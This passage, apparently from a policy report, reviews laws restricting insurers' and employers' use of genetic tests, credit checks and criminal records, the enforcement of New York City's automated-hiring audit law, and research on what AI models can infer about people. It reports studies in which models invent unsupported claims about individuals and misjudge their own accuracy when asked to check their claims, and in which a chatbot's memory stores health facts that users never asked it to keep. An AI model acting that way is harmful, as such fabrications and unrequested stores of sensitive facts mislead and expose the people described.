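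The Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026), which replaced the voluntary limits, avoids several of GINA's weaknesses. It covers epigenetic tests, and tests of proteins and other biological markers when someone uses them to predict disease. Its literal wording could include a routine cholesterol test, but the government can make exceptions by regulation. An insurer breaks the law if it seeks or uses protected information during underwriting, even if the information made no difference to the decision, so nobody has to prove what influenced it. Applicants may volunteer a favorable result, and the insurer may use it with their written consent.

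*Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that fines can reach A$1.65 million. The law has been in force for only two months, which is too short to judge its effects. The Actuaries Institute had warned that a total ban would probably raise premiums for everyone. In a later submission it supported the legislation but repeated its concern about long-term risks and asked the government to collect regular data on genetic testing. The act requires a review every five years, and that data would make the reviews much more useful.

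### Bans on employers' credit checks

When legislatures restricted the use of credit reports and criminal records in hiring, employers already knew what the records contained and had systems for checking them. Studies of these bans therefore give only indirect evidence about laws passed before a technology matures, when employers have less to replace.

Eleven US states restricted employers' use of credit reports between 2007 and the mid-2010s, most of them with exceptions for jobs such as those that involve handling money. Several research teams have compared workers or job advertisements in these states with those elsewhere.

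People with damaged credit seem to have benefited. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Leora Friedberg, Richard Hynes and Nathaniel Pattison, 2021) found that unemployed people who had recently had trouble paying their bills became about 25 percent more likely to find a job. *"No More Credit Score"* (Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag, 2016) found that employment rose by 2.3 to 3.3 percent in the neighborhoods with the lowest credit scores.

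But employers also looked for other information. Clifford and Shoag found that job advertisements in the affected states asked for more education and experience. They estimated that the bans left Black workers and people under 22 relatively worse off, as the theory of statistical discrimination predicts.

Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson reached a similar conclusion about Black workers in *Deleting a Signal*. After a ban, Black job seekers were less likely to find work, and those who were hired were about three percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily. Bartik and Nelson argue that interviews and other screening methods are less accurate for Black applicants, who therefore lose more when employers can't use credit reports, a relatively precise source of information. They don't think the main cause is employers guessing from group averages. A ban can therefore hurt a group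 with lower average credit scores if credit reports helped employers identify the group's stronger candidates.

Employers may also have become more cautious about hiring. Kristle Romero Cortés, Andrew Glover and Murat Tasci (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, found that vacancies fell by 5.5 percent in affected occupations compared with exempt ones. The fall was smaller in occupations where employers had other common ways to judge applicants.

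These effects are surprisingly large, given how little a bad credit record seems to matter to most workers. Bankruptcies disappear from American credit reports after seven or ten years, depending on the type. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Will Dobbie and colleagues (2020) followed people as this happened and found that their credit scores and borrowing rose sharply, but their employment and earnings hardly changed. This does not contradict the other studies, because an old bankruptcy may matter less to an employer than a recent unpaid debt. But it is a reason to doubt their largest estimates.

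### Ban-the-box laws

Many job application forms have a box for applicants to tick if they have a criminal record. "Ban the box" laws remove that question and make employers wait until later in hiring to ask it or run a background check. These laws are weaker than most use restrictions because the employer may still learn of the record and reject the applicant.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, directly tested how ban-the-box laws affect discrimination. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted its law. They randomly gave each applicant a name common among either Black or white men, and either a felony conviction or a clean record.

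Where employers asked about records, applicants without one were 63 percent more likely to get a callback. At employers that had to remove the box, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more afterward. Agan and Starr argue that such a large increase implies that employers overestimated the real difference in conviction rates between the groups. In the earlier formula, this would mean employers set δ, the link between the group and the hidden fact, too high.

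The experiment is strong evidence about callbacks because the researchers controlled everything employers saw. It could not show who got the jobs, and real applicants whom one employer overlooked might have found work elsewhere.

Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied how these laws affected employment. They compared places that adopted the laws at different times, using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of work. The laws reduced employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5 percent.

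Critics found such a large effect hard to believe because many of the laws in that period applied only to government jobs. Doleac and Hansen answered that private employers may have followed the government's example.

Anne Burton and David Wasser rechecked the result in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* and found that the original study had recorded some of the laws incorrectly. After they fixed those errors, the Current Population Survey still showed a similar drop in employment, but the much larger American Community Survey no longer showed a significant effect. The two estimates now differed significantly, and Burton and Wasser could not fully explain why. A real drop of that size should have been easier to detect in the larger survey, so the finding is much less certain than it first seemed.

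Terry-Ann Craigie (2020), in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment*, found that ban-the-box laws made people with convictions about 30 percent more likely to hold government jobs. She found no evidence that young, low-skilled minority men lost work. Evan Rose (2021) used Washington State's employment and conviction records to study a 2013 Seattle law that covered private employers, and found that it made almost no difference to the jobs or earnings of people with convictions. Rose suggests that employers may have checked records later, or that people with convictions may already have been applying mainly to employers that did not mind a record.

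These results can be reconciled. Employers in Agan and Starr's experiment probably did treat Black applicants worse at the first stage, but the laws may not have noticeably reduced Black men's employment overall, because most jobs were not affected and applicants rejected by one employer could look elsewhere. The evidence that the laws increased discrimination in callbacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reduced Black men's employment across the economy.

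### How the theory did

Of the predicted effects of these laws, statistical discrimination has the best evidence. In one careful experiment, employers relied more on race after they lost access to individual records, and the credit-check studies suggest the same. Economists still disagree about how many people lost jobs as a result.

Adverse selection theory correctly predicts what individual customers do. For example, people at risk of Huntington's disease bought more insurance. The theory has not predicted well how whole markets behave, since Britain and Canada have not had the premium spiral that critics feared. Customers in both countries did know more than insurers, but few people had taken tests that predicted serious illness, and insurers could still use family history.

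Evidence from car insurance in Europe supports the theory's claim about proxies. From December 2012, a ruling by the EU's highest court barred insurers from charging men and women different prices. Stephen McDonald, an economist then at Newcastle University, compared British quotes before and after the change. Among young drivers, he found signs that quotes had risen for people in mostly male occupations relative to those in mostly female ones. The ban covered sex, which was obvious to insurers and closely linked to their other data. No comparable study has checked whether insurers barred from using genetic tests now put more weight on family history.

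Researchers have not directly tested the remaining prediction, that banning a useless predictor causes no side effects. The best opportunity was the 1988 federal polygraph ban, but nobody appears to have compared how hiring or theft changed after it in states that already had their own bans and in states that did not.

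## Surveys and compliance checks

State laws that barred employers and insurers from discriminating on genetic data had no detectable effect on how many people took genetic tests. The laws may have failed to reassure people because they had never heard of them. Surveys can test this by asking people what they know and what they fear. Researchers can also check whether firms obey a law by looking at what the firms do, instead of waiting for someone to sue.

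### What people know about GINA

Lenartz and colleagues surveyed the US general population in 2020, twelve years after GINA passed. According to *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients*, they found that people understood the act poorly and still worried about genetic discrimination.

Many doctors who might tell patients about GINA know little about it themselves. *Primary Care Physician Experiences with Integrated Population-Scale Genetic Testing* (2020) surveyed doctors whose practices had made genetic testing part of ordinary care. Only 4 percent were very familiar with GINA, and 33 percent knew nothing about it. About 92 percent worried that life insurers would discriminate against their patients, and 60 percent worried about health insurers. The doctors were right to worry more about life insurers, which GINA does not cover, but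 both GINA and the Affordable Care Act forbid health insurers to discriminate based on genetic information.

Explaining the act accurately can also alarm people. *Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish‐Language Consent Materials for Biobanks* (2019) tested consent forms for a biobank, which stores samples for medical research. Many participants found the passage on GINA confusing. Some did not see why a form about research mentioned life insurance, and others thought the passage contradicted an earlier promise not to share their information with insurers. Both statements could be true. The biobank can keep its data private, but GINA does not stop life insurers from using results they get elsewhere.

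*Black Women's Confidence in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act* (2019), a survey of 94 women, recommended teaching women about the act to build their confidence in it. The reactions to the biobank forms suggest that such teaching could lower their confidence if it explains that the act does not cover life insurance.

Canadian researchers have asked more detailed questions. *Genetic discrimination in insurance and employment based on personalized risk stratification* gave about 3,000 women in Ontario and Quebec three statements about employers:

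| Statement | Correct | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant who refuses access to her medical record might lose the job (false) | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| A woman's breast cancer risk does not affect her ability to get a job (true) | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| An employer may ask for an applicant's medical record to assess her health for the job (false) | 59% | 15% | 27% |

Most of the women who gave a definite answer were right, which is better than guessing. But the first two statements partly measure trust, because a woman who knows the law might still expect an employer to break it and so give a "wrong" answer. In an earlier Canadian survey, *Risk-Stratified Approach to Breast Cancer Screening in Canada*, many women answered "I don't know" to all nine questions about the law. Some of that uncertainty was reasonable, since the courts were still debating whether Canada's genetic discrimination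 act was constitutional.

### How many Americans have taken a genetic test

More people are taking genetic tests, whatever they know about the law. *Trends in awareness and uptake of genetic testing* (Naaseh, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a national health survey run by the National Cancer Institute. The share of adults who had heard of genetic tests rose from 37 percent in 2011 to 82 percent in 2022, and the share who had taken one rose from 21.4 percent in 2020 to 35.6 percent in 2022.

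Both test-taking figures include ancestry tests, which people often buy out of curiosity, so they are far higher than the 0.54 percent who had taken a cancer risk test in the surveys Miller and Tucker used. When the analysis was limited to health-related tests, about 8 percent of people aged 18 to 34 had taken one. People who had had cancer were much more likely to have done so.

Some of the 14-point rise between 2020 and 2022 may also come from a change in the questions. The 2020 survey listed ancestry, health risk and cancer tests. The 2022 survey added tests for personal traits and prenatal carrier tests, and explained each kind, which could have reminded people of tests they had forgotten. Results can also change sharply when the wording stays the same. The awareness question was identical in 2011, 2012 and 2014, but the share who said yes rose from 37 to 51 percent and then fell to 38.

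Even so, the increase is probably not entirely an artifact. As more workers have genetic test results, a lack of results becomes a weaker explanation for why there are so few GINA lawsuits.

### What genetic counselors see

Genetic counselors explain tests to patients and help them decide whether to take one, so they see fear of discrimination firsthand. In June and July 2024, the study of cardiovascular genetic counselors surveyed 121 who treated patients with inherited heart conditions. About three-quarters worked in the United States, and the rest in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

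Of these counselors, 77 percent had seen at least one patient who declined a test because of worries about life insurance, and 21 percent had seen at least one patient whom an insurer refused because of a test result. The shares of patients affected could be tiny. Suppose each counselor has seen 300 patients. If one patient in 200 declined a test over life insurance, about 78 percent of counselors would have met at least one. If insurers refused one patient in 1,300 because of a result, about 21 percent would have met one.

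Exaggerated fear is only one possible cause of the gap between fear and experience. Someone who declines a test has no result for an insurer to use, so fear reduces the number of refusals. A counselor is also usually present when a patient declines a test, but hears about an insurer's refusal only if the patient returns and mentions it. Insurers also often have other grounds for refusing people with heart conditions. The paper cites a study of people with sudden arrhythmia syndromes, or at risk of them, in which about a third had been unable to get life insurance, mostly because of an existing condition.

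About 83 percent of the American counselors reported that a patient had declined a test because of concerns about life insurance, compared with 63 percent of those abroad. The difference is consistent with the restrictions in Britain, Canada and Australia reassuring some patients, but it also shows that others remain afraid despite them. The two groups reported insurance refusals at nearly the same rate, 21 and 19 percent. However, the 19 percent represents only six counselors, some of whom may have been remembering cases from before the restrictions.

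The survey probably overstates both problems, because only about 35 percent of eligible counselors answered and those with a troubling case had more reason to do so. It also covers only one specialty. A survey of patients would show more directly how often fear leads them to decline a test. In one study of cancer patients that the paper cites, fear of insurance discrimination was the second most common reason for declining.

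Counselors do not always discuss insurance with their patients. While 74 percent said they would always or often discuss life insurance with an adult without symptoms, only 39 percent said so for an adult who already had the condition. This difference makes sense, because an insurer can refuse someone who has the condition on the diagnosis alone. Counselors also gave less defensible reasons for not discussing insurance, with half citing forgetting and 31 percent a lack of time. Only 59 percent of American counselors knew where to look up their state's law, although only state law can limit what life insurers there do with a test result.

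### What New York City's hiring law requires

Compliance is easier to check when a law makes firms publish proof of it. New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use automated hiring software only if they meet three conditions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) lists them in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*: someone must have audited the tool for bias within the past year, the employer must publish information about the audit, and candidates must get notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool. DCWP began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

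An independent auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

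The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human decisions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give its scores. As in the Massachusetts lie detector cases, an applicant usually cannot see the fact that decides whether the law applies.

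Employers face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Job applicants have no right to sue.

### Why nobody can calculate a violation rate

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
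|---|---|---|---|
| With a New York City job open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without one | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These results do not show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its site may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may not know about the law, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. The law also allows employers to send notices by email, which the students would not have received because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a researcher can count the employers that show they comply but cannot tell which of the others are violating the law.

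They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere, so it would be complying fully without having to publish anything.

The sample came mostly from companies that hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff. A later, wider search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this gap does not prove violations either.

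Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers have a financial reason not to post an audit. Wright and colleagues put the largest fine for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit that uses the audit as evidence could cost much more.

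Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, so the audits generally cannot place them in a group. Suppose that in the earlier example another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool advanced four of them. The true rate for women would be 44 out of 120, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often lower the ratios in published audits below the threshold.

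### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested this process by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of those calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

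DCWP had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits, so they were among the most visibly compliant in the city. The review did not cover employers that published no audit.

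The reviews disagree about whether DCWP may investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not let it, but the Comptroller concluded that it may but rarely does. If the Comptroller is right, the department could ask an employer how it uses its software, which is information outside researchers lack.

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it was unlikely to see any because it had received few complaints and its review had missed most of the potential problems. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to give clearer instructions for complaints and read audits more closely. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

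The law was still in force in late 2026, under a city government that wanted to regulate companies more strictly. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his plan for AI emphasized enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, notes that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Stricter enforcement is only a forecast, and Levine's early initiatives have also covered pricing and subscriptions, which compete for the same staff. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

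Connecticut has borrowed from the New York law but does not require audits. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants that they use an automated tool, what it is for and what data it uses (Cunningham and Witt 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). A court may take an employer's voluntary bias testing into account. Applicants may miss the notices, since the Cornell students struggled to find New York's even when employers had posted them.

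### Checks on the older laws

Few checks of the older laws are comparable to these searches. The FTC's study of credit reports is the closest in scale, but it measured errors in the files, not whether the lenders and employers who bought reports had a permissible purpose, which outsiders cannot see. Nobody seems to have counted private polygraph tests since the 1988 ban. The published figures on India's clinics mainly count registrations and prosecutions, so they depend on how hard each state looks for violations.

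Among the older rules, Massachusetts's required notice about lie detectors is probably checked most closely, because plaintiffs' lawyers can earn money when it is missing. Nobody has the same incentive to look for missing audits in New York City, where applicants cannot sue.

GINA's ban on asking about relatives' illnesses is harder to check from outside. Researchers can send made-up applications to thousands of employers, as Agan and Starr did, but employers usually ask medical questions only after offering someone the job. A researcher would have to recruit real applicants who had received job offers and ask them to keep the questionnaire.

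## Experiments: what AI models can infer about people

GINA's ban on asking about relatives' illnesses only works if an employer has to ask to find out. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can guess many personal facts from text that people wrote for other reasons. Other AI models forecast disease from medical records or estimate personality from photographs. The accuracy of all these models varies widely, and some of the most impressive results come from tests on people whose personal facts were unusually easy to infer.

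### Personal facts from ordinary writing

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine language models could infer eight facts about each of 520 Reddit users from their comments. The most accurate model, GPT-4, got 85.5 percent right on its first guess, ranging from 62.5 percent for income to 98 percent for sex. From one comment about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, it correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver. The model cost about a hundredth as much as human labelers and took 1/240 of the time. After a commercial tool removed place names and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 still got 55 percent of locations right, down from 86 percent.

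The researchers labeled the profiles themselves by reading them, so these figures measure how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. They also chose forums where people tend to reveal such facts and dropped labels they were unsure of.

A later paper, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), compared three methods on 208 Reddit users, using facts they had displayed on their own profiles and removing comments that directly gave away the answer. The simplest method, which gives GPT-4o all the comments at once, got 92 percent of ages and sexes right. The grading on age was lenient, because a guessed range counted as correct if it contained the real age.

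Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran the most realistic test, reported in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and filled in a survey. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a freely available model. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false positives.

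| Fact | Always guessing the most common answer | Conventional machine learning | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was only slightly better than the older method at inferring age, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It classified half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it put about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, usually the United States or Britain.

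For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. The best score for income was 0.62, from Google searches, and the best for voting preference was 0.52, from ChatGPT. A lender would gain little from such a poor income estimate because it can ask for a payslip. An advertiser has more reason to use the estimate, since it has no payslip and loses little if it guesses wrong.

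Employers and insurers are more likely to want facts that people keep to themselves, such as an illness or a pregnancy. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found personal health information in 21 percent of 179,057 chatbot conversations from the same donated histories. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user for later chats, sometimes turned a passing symptom into a lasting diagnosis. ChatGPT created more than 95 percent of the stored entries without a request from the user.

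An employer would normally have no access to those conversations, but it may receive messages that an AI assistant writes for someone. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how five recent models answered routine requests, such as a hotel booking, for invented users whose stored history included a sensitive fact. An assistant that asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast has revealed diabetes without naming it. When the researchers told the models to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive fact, but a second model reading its replies could still guess it within three tries in 25 percent of cases, after subtracting lucky guesses. For the other four models, the figure ranged from 16 to 37 percent.

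These figures overstate the risk from a single email, because the researchers generated five replies to each request and counted a leak if any of them revealed the fact. Real users may also have less revealing histories. But an employer could learn about a worker's pregnancy this way without asking anything or buying any data.

### Facts that models make up

A person can lose a job over a wrong guess as easily as over a right one. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and asked for things like a birthday gift idea or a letter of recommendation. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of the claims about the person were stereotypes or had no basis in the three facts. Another AI model graded the claims, and in a sample it agreed with a human grader 95 percent of the time on whether a claim went too far.

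Some of the tasks were almost impossible to do without inventing details. The rate was 59 percent when the model had to describe the person's apartment and 27 percent when it had to suggest a gift. An employer that asks a model to sum up an applicant's character from a résumé is making a similar request.

Asking the models to check their own claims did not solve the problem. Those that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, though this pattern is uncertain because there were only 12 models. An employer that chose its software by how confident it sounded could end up with one of the worst.

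### Who wrote an anonymous post

Employers can already read what applicants post under their own names. People often use pseudonyms to discuss things they would not want an employer to see, and language models may help link those posts to the people who wrote them.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The users had all linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed those links and other direct identifiers before the agent searched. The agent correctly identified 226 users, named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

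In a larger test with a different method, the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 percent of accepted matches were correct. The language models linked 45 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 percent for an older technique. In a harder test, the models correctly matched only 2.8 percent of Reddit users across film forums.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who once linked their account to their real name are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. In most of these tests, every account also had a true match among the candidates. An employer looking for an applicant's secret account would not know whether one existed. The more applicants who had no such account, the larger the share of matches that would be wrong.

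Individual writers have reported more dramatic results. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that Claude Opus 4.7 recognized her from unpublished drafts, including some from high school. Attempts to repeat this had mixed results. In the online discussion *Claude knows who you are*, one person reported four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on subject matter than on writing style. Piper has published much more writing that a model could learn from than most job applicants have.

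An employer screening thousands of people would probably find the cost acceptable but the success rate too low. The method is more useful to someone who already wants to expose a particular person.

### Disease forecasts from medical records

Delphi-2M predicts disease in much the way a language model predicts words. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on the records of about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. It forecasts a person's rates of more than 1,000 diseases from their past diagnoses, their age at each diagnosis, and their sex, weight, smoking and drinking. It uses no DNA or family history.

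The standard measure of such forecasts is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a person who goes on to develop the disease than to a similar person who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76 for a person's next diagnosis and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors use, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test. Its best score was 0.97, for death, which should interest life insurers. However, next-event scores partly reflect illnesses that had already begun.

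A score of 0.70 is much more useful to an insurer than to an employer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 workers will develop a disease within ten years, and an employer rejects the 100 with the highest forecasts. If risk scores follow bell curves, about 14 of those 100 would develop the disease, compared with five if the employer chose at random. The employer would have rejected 86 people who would not develop the disease in that time, and missed 36 who would. An insurer does not need to be right about each person, because it can charge all 100 more if the group has nearly three times the average rate of the disease.

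Delphi-2M's forecasts held up fairly well abroad. Without retraining, it scored 0.67 on 1.9 million Danes, compared with 0.69 in a similar British test. UK Biobank's volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, and the model has little data on people over 80. It also learned quirks of record keeping. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher for people who had any other hospital record. An insurer using it could therefore offer a lower price to someone whose hospital records were missing.

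*High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes a newer model that also simulates laboratory results and the timing of events to the minute. Its simulated patients had major medical events about as often as real ones, but a model can match the overall rates and still be wrong about who falls ill. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that such systems can produce medical histories that look plausible but are not clinically valid.

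Shmatko and colleagues suggest that insurers could use Delphi's forecasts, combined across many people, to plan for future health needs. It would also be technically possible for an insurer with the records to use the individual forecasts. Life insurers are the most likely buyers because they already ask applicants about their medical history.

### Personality from writing and faces

Personality inferences are harder to test because the usual measure is a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which GPT models inferred personality from Facebook posts and other writing. Their estimates correlated with people's own answers at about 0.25 to 0.40, so they accounted for at most about 16 percent of the variation in those answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites a more favorable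 study, in which GPT-4's predictions of questionnaire answers agreed strongly with people's own. Even a perfect personality score, however, would only partly predict job performance, which is what an employer wants to know.

Inferences from faces are the most contested. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, estimated five personality traits from the LinkedIn photos of 96,000 MBA graduates. The estimates helped predict pay, career progress and the rank of each person's school about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background, but had little connection with test scores. In an earlier abstract, *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, the researchers noted that any employer could obtain the measure, that it was harder to manipulate than a survey, and that firms could adopt it widely for hiring and promotion.

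The comparison with race makes the finding less useful than it sounds, because race also predicts pay and employers may not lawfully hire by it. Employers saw these graduates' faces too. If interviewers favor a certain look, people who have it will earn more, and a model that predicts pay from faces will partly measure that preference. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary?* gives the researchers' possible explanations, which include genes and hormones that affect both face and character, and how other people treat someone because of their face. The study cannot cleanly separate these explanations, and its sample of MBA graduates with LinkedIn photos is narrow.

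Gizmodo's *We're doing AI phrenology again* compared the study to reading character from the skull, and noted that investigations had found commercial personality tools extremely unreliable. Guenzel and colleagues warn that employers' growing use of such measures could lead to statistical discrimination. Employers have used such tools before despite their poor validity. In a 2025 presentation, Guenzel and colleagues quoted HireVue's past claim that its video assessments gave "excellent insight into attributes like social intelligence".

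### Honesty and emotion

The evidence that software can detect dishonesty from speech or video is weaker still. People are poor at this themselves. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many experiments and found that people correctly judged whether a statement was true or a lie 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

Voice stress software has done little better outside the laboratory. In a field test for the US National Institute of Justice, published in 2008, researchers asked more than 300 people in an Oklahoma jail about recent drug use and checked the answers with urine tests. Two commercial programs flagged 15 percent of those who lied and about 8 percent of those who told the truth.

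A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concluded that people do not show the same emotion in the same way often enough for an observer to infer it reliably from their faces. Angry people scowled less than a third of the time, for example, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces because doing so added little to the predictions it could make from their words.

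Current models may do better than the software in these tests, but nobody seems to have published a comparable field test on real job applicants. Such a test would be hard to run because the researchers would need to know which applicants had lied.

Employers might buy such software anyway, as they bought polygraph tests. But software that secretly scores a recorded interview cannot prompt confessions as polygraph tests did, so it is useful only if it is accurate.

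### How the laws' definitions apply

Under GINA, whether the law covers an inference like these depends on the source of the information. Under the federal polygraph act, it depends mainly on the purpose of the device, and under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, it depends on the supplier and purpose of the report. Accuracy does not affect coverage under any of these laws. In the table, "settled" means that the text of a law or regulation, or a court ruling, gives a clear answer.

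| AI inference | Legal question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease forecast from a person's own diagnoses, weight and smoking | Is it genetic information? | No | Settled, if the records contain no genetic tests or relatives' illnesses |
| The same forecast from records that do include relatives' illnesses | Is it genetic information? | Probably yes | Open |
| A guess from someone's posts or purchases that she carries a cancer variant | Is it genetic information? | Probably not, since there was no test | Open |
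| Honesty score from stress in the voice | Is the software a lie detector under federal law? | Yes | Settled |
| Honesty score from facial movements | Is the software a lie detector under federal law? | Possibly, as a "similar device" | Open |
| Honesty score from an interview transcript | Is the software a lie detector under federal law? | Probably not, since the rules exclude oral honesty tests | Open |
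| General interview score from software that could also judge honesty | Is the software a lie detector in Massachusetts? | Not unless the employer uses it for that, one judge held | Open; a federal appeals court heard the case in July 2026 |
| Score an employer produces itself from an application, with a general-purpose model | Is it a consumer report? | No, since nobody supplies a report to the employer | Largely settled |
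| Score from a vendor that adds data of its own | Is it a consumer report? | Disputed in the Eightfold case | Open |
| Anonymous posts that a screening firm links to applicants and sells to employers | Is it a consumer report? | Yes, if the firm does this regularly | Settled |
| An applicant's sex, inferred by a lender's model | Does using it break the lending law? | Yes if deliberate; the CFPB says no if nobody intended it | Open for unintended use |

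The first two rows can be hard to tell apart. Delphi-2M uses codes for diseases a person has had, but the international coding system also has codes for a family history of cancer and other illnesses. American medical records often include these codes. A company that trained a similar model on every code in patients' files could unintentionally bring family history into its forecasts, and an employer that used those forecasts might break GINA.

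In the face study, the researchers suggest that genes may partly explain the link between faces and personality. GINA still does not cover a personality score based on a photograph, because a photograph is not a genetic test.

In-house scoring matters most with general-purpose models. If an employer asks a chatbot to rank 500 applications by reliability, the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require the employer to tell the applicants or let them correct mistakes. If the chatbot also searches the web for information about each applicant, a rejected applicant could argue that the AI company is gathering information on people for employers, much as a credit bureau does. The company would probably reply that the employer is the one using the tool, an argument that worked for Fannie Mae in 2019. No court appears to have decided a case like this.

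## From the old laws to rules for AI

Advocates of restricting how people use AI's predictions can point out that legislatures have restricted the use of predictions before. Credit files and genetic tests stayed legal and their industries grew, yet Congress still forbade certain people to act on the results. The strength of this precedent depends on what advocates use it to prove.

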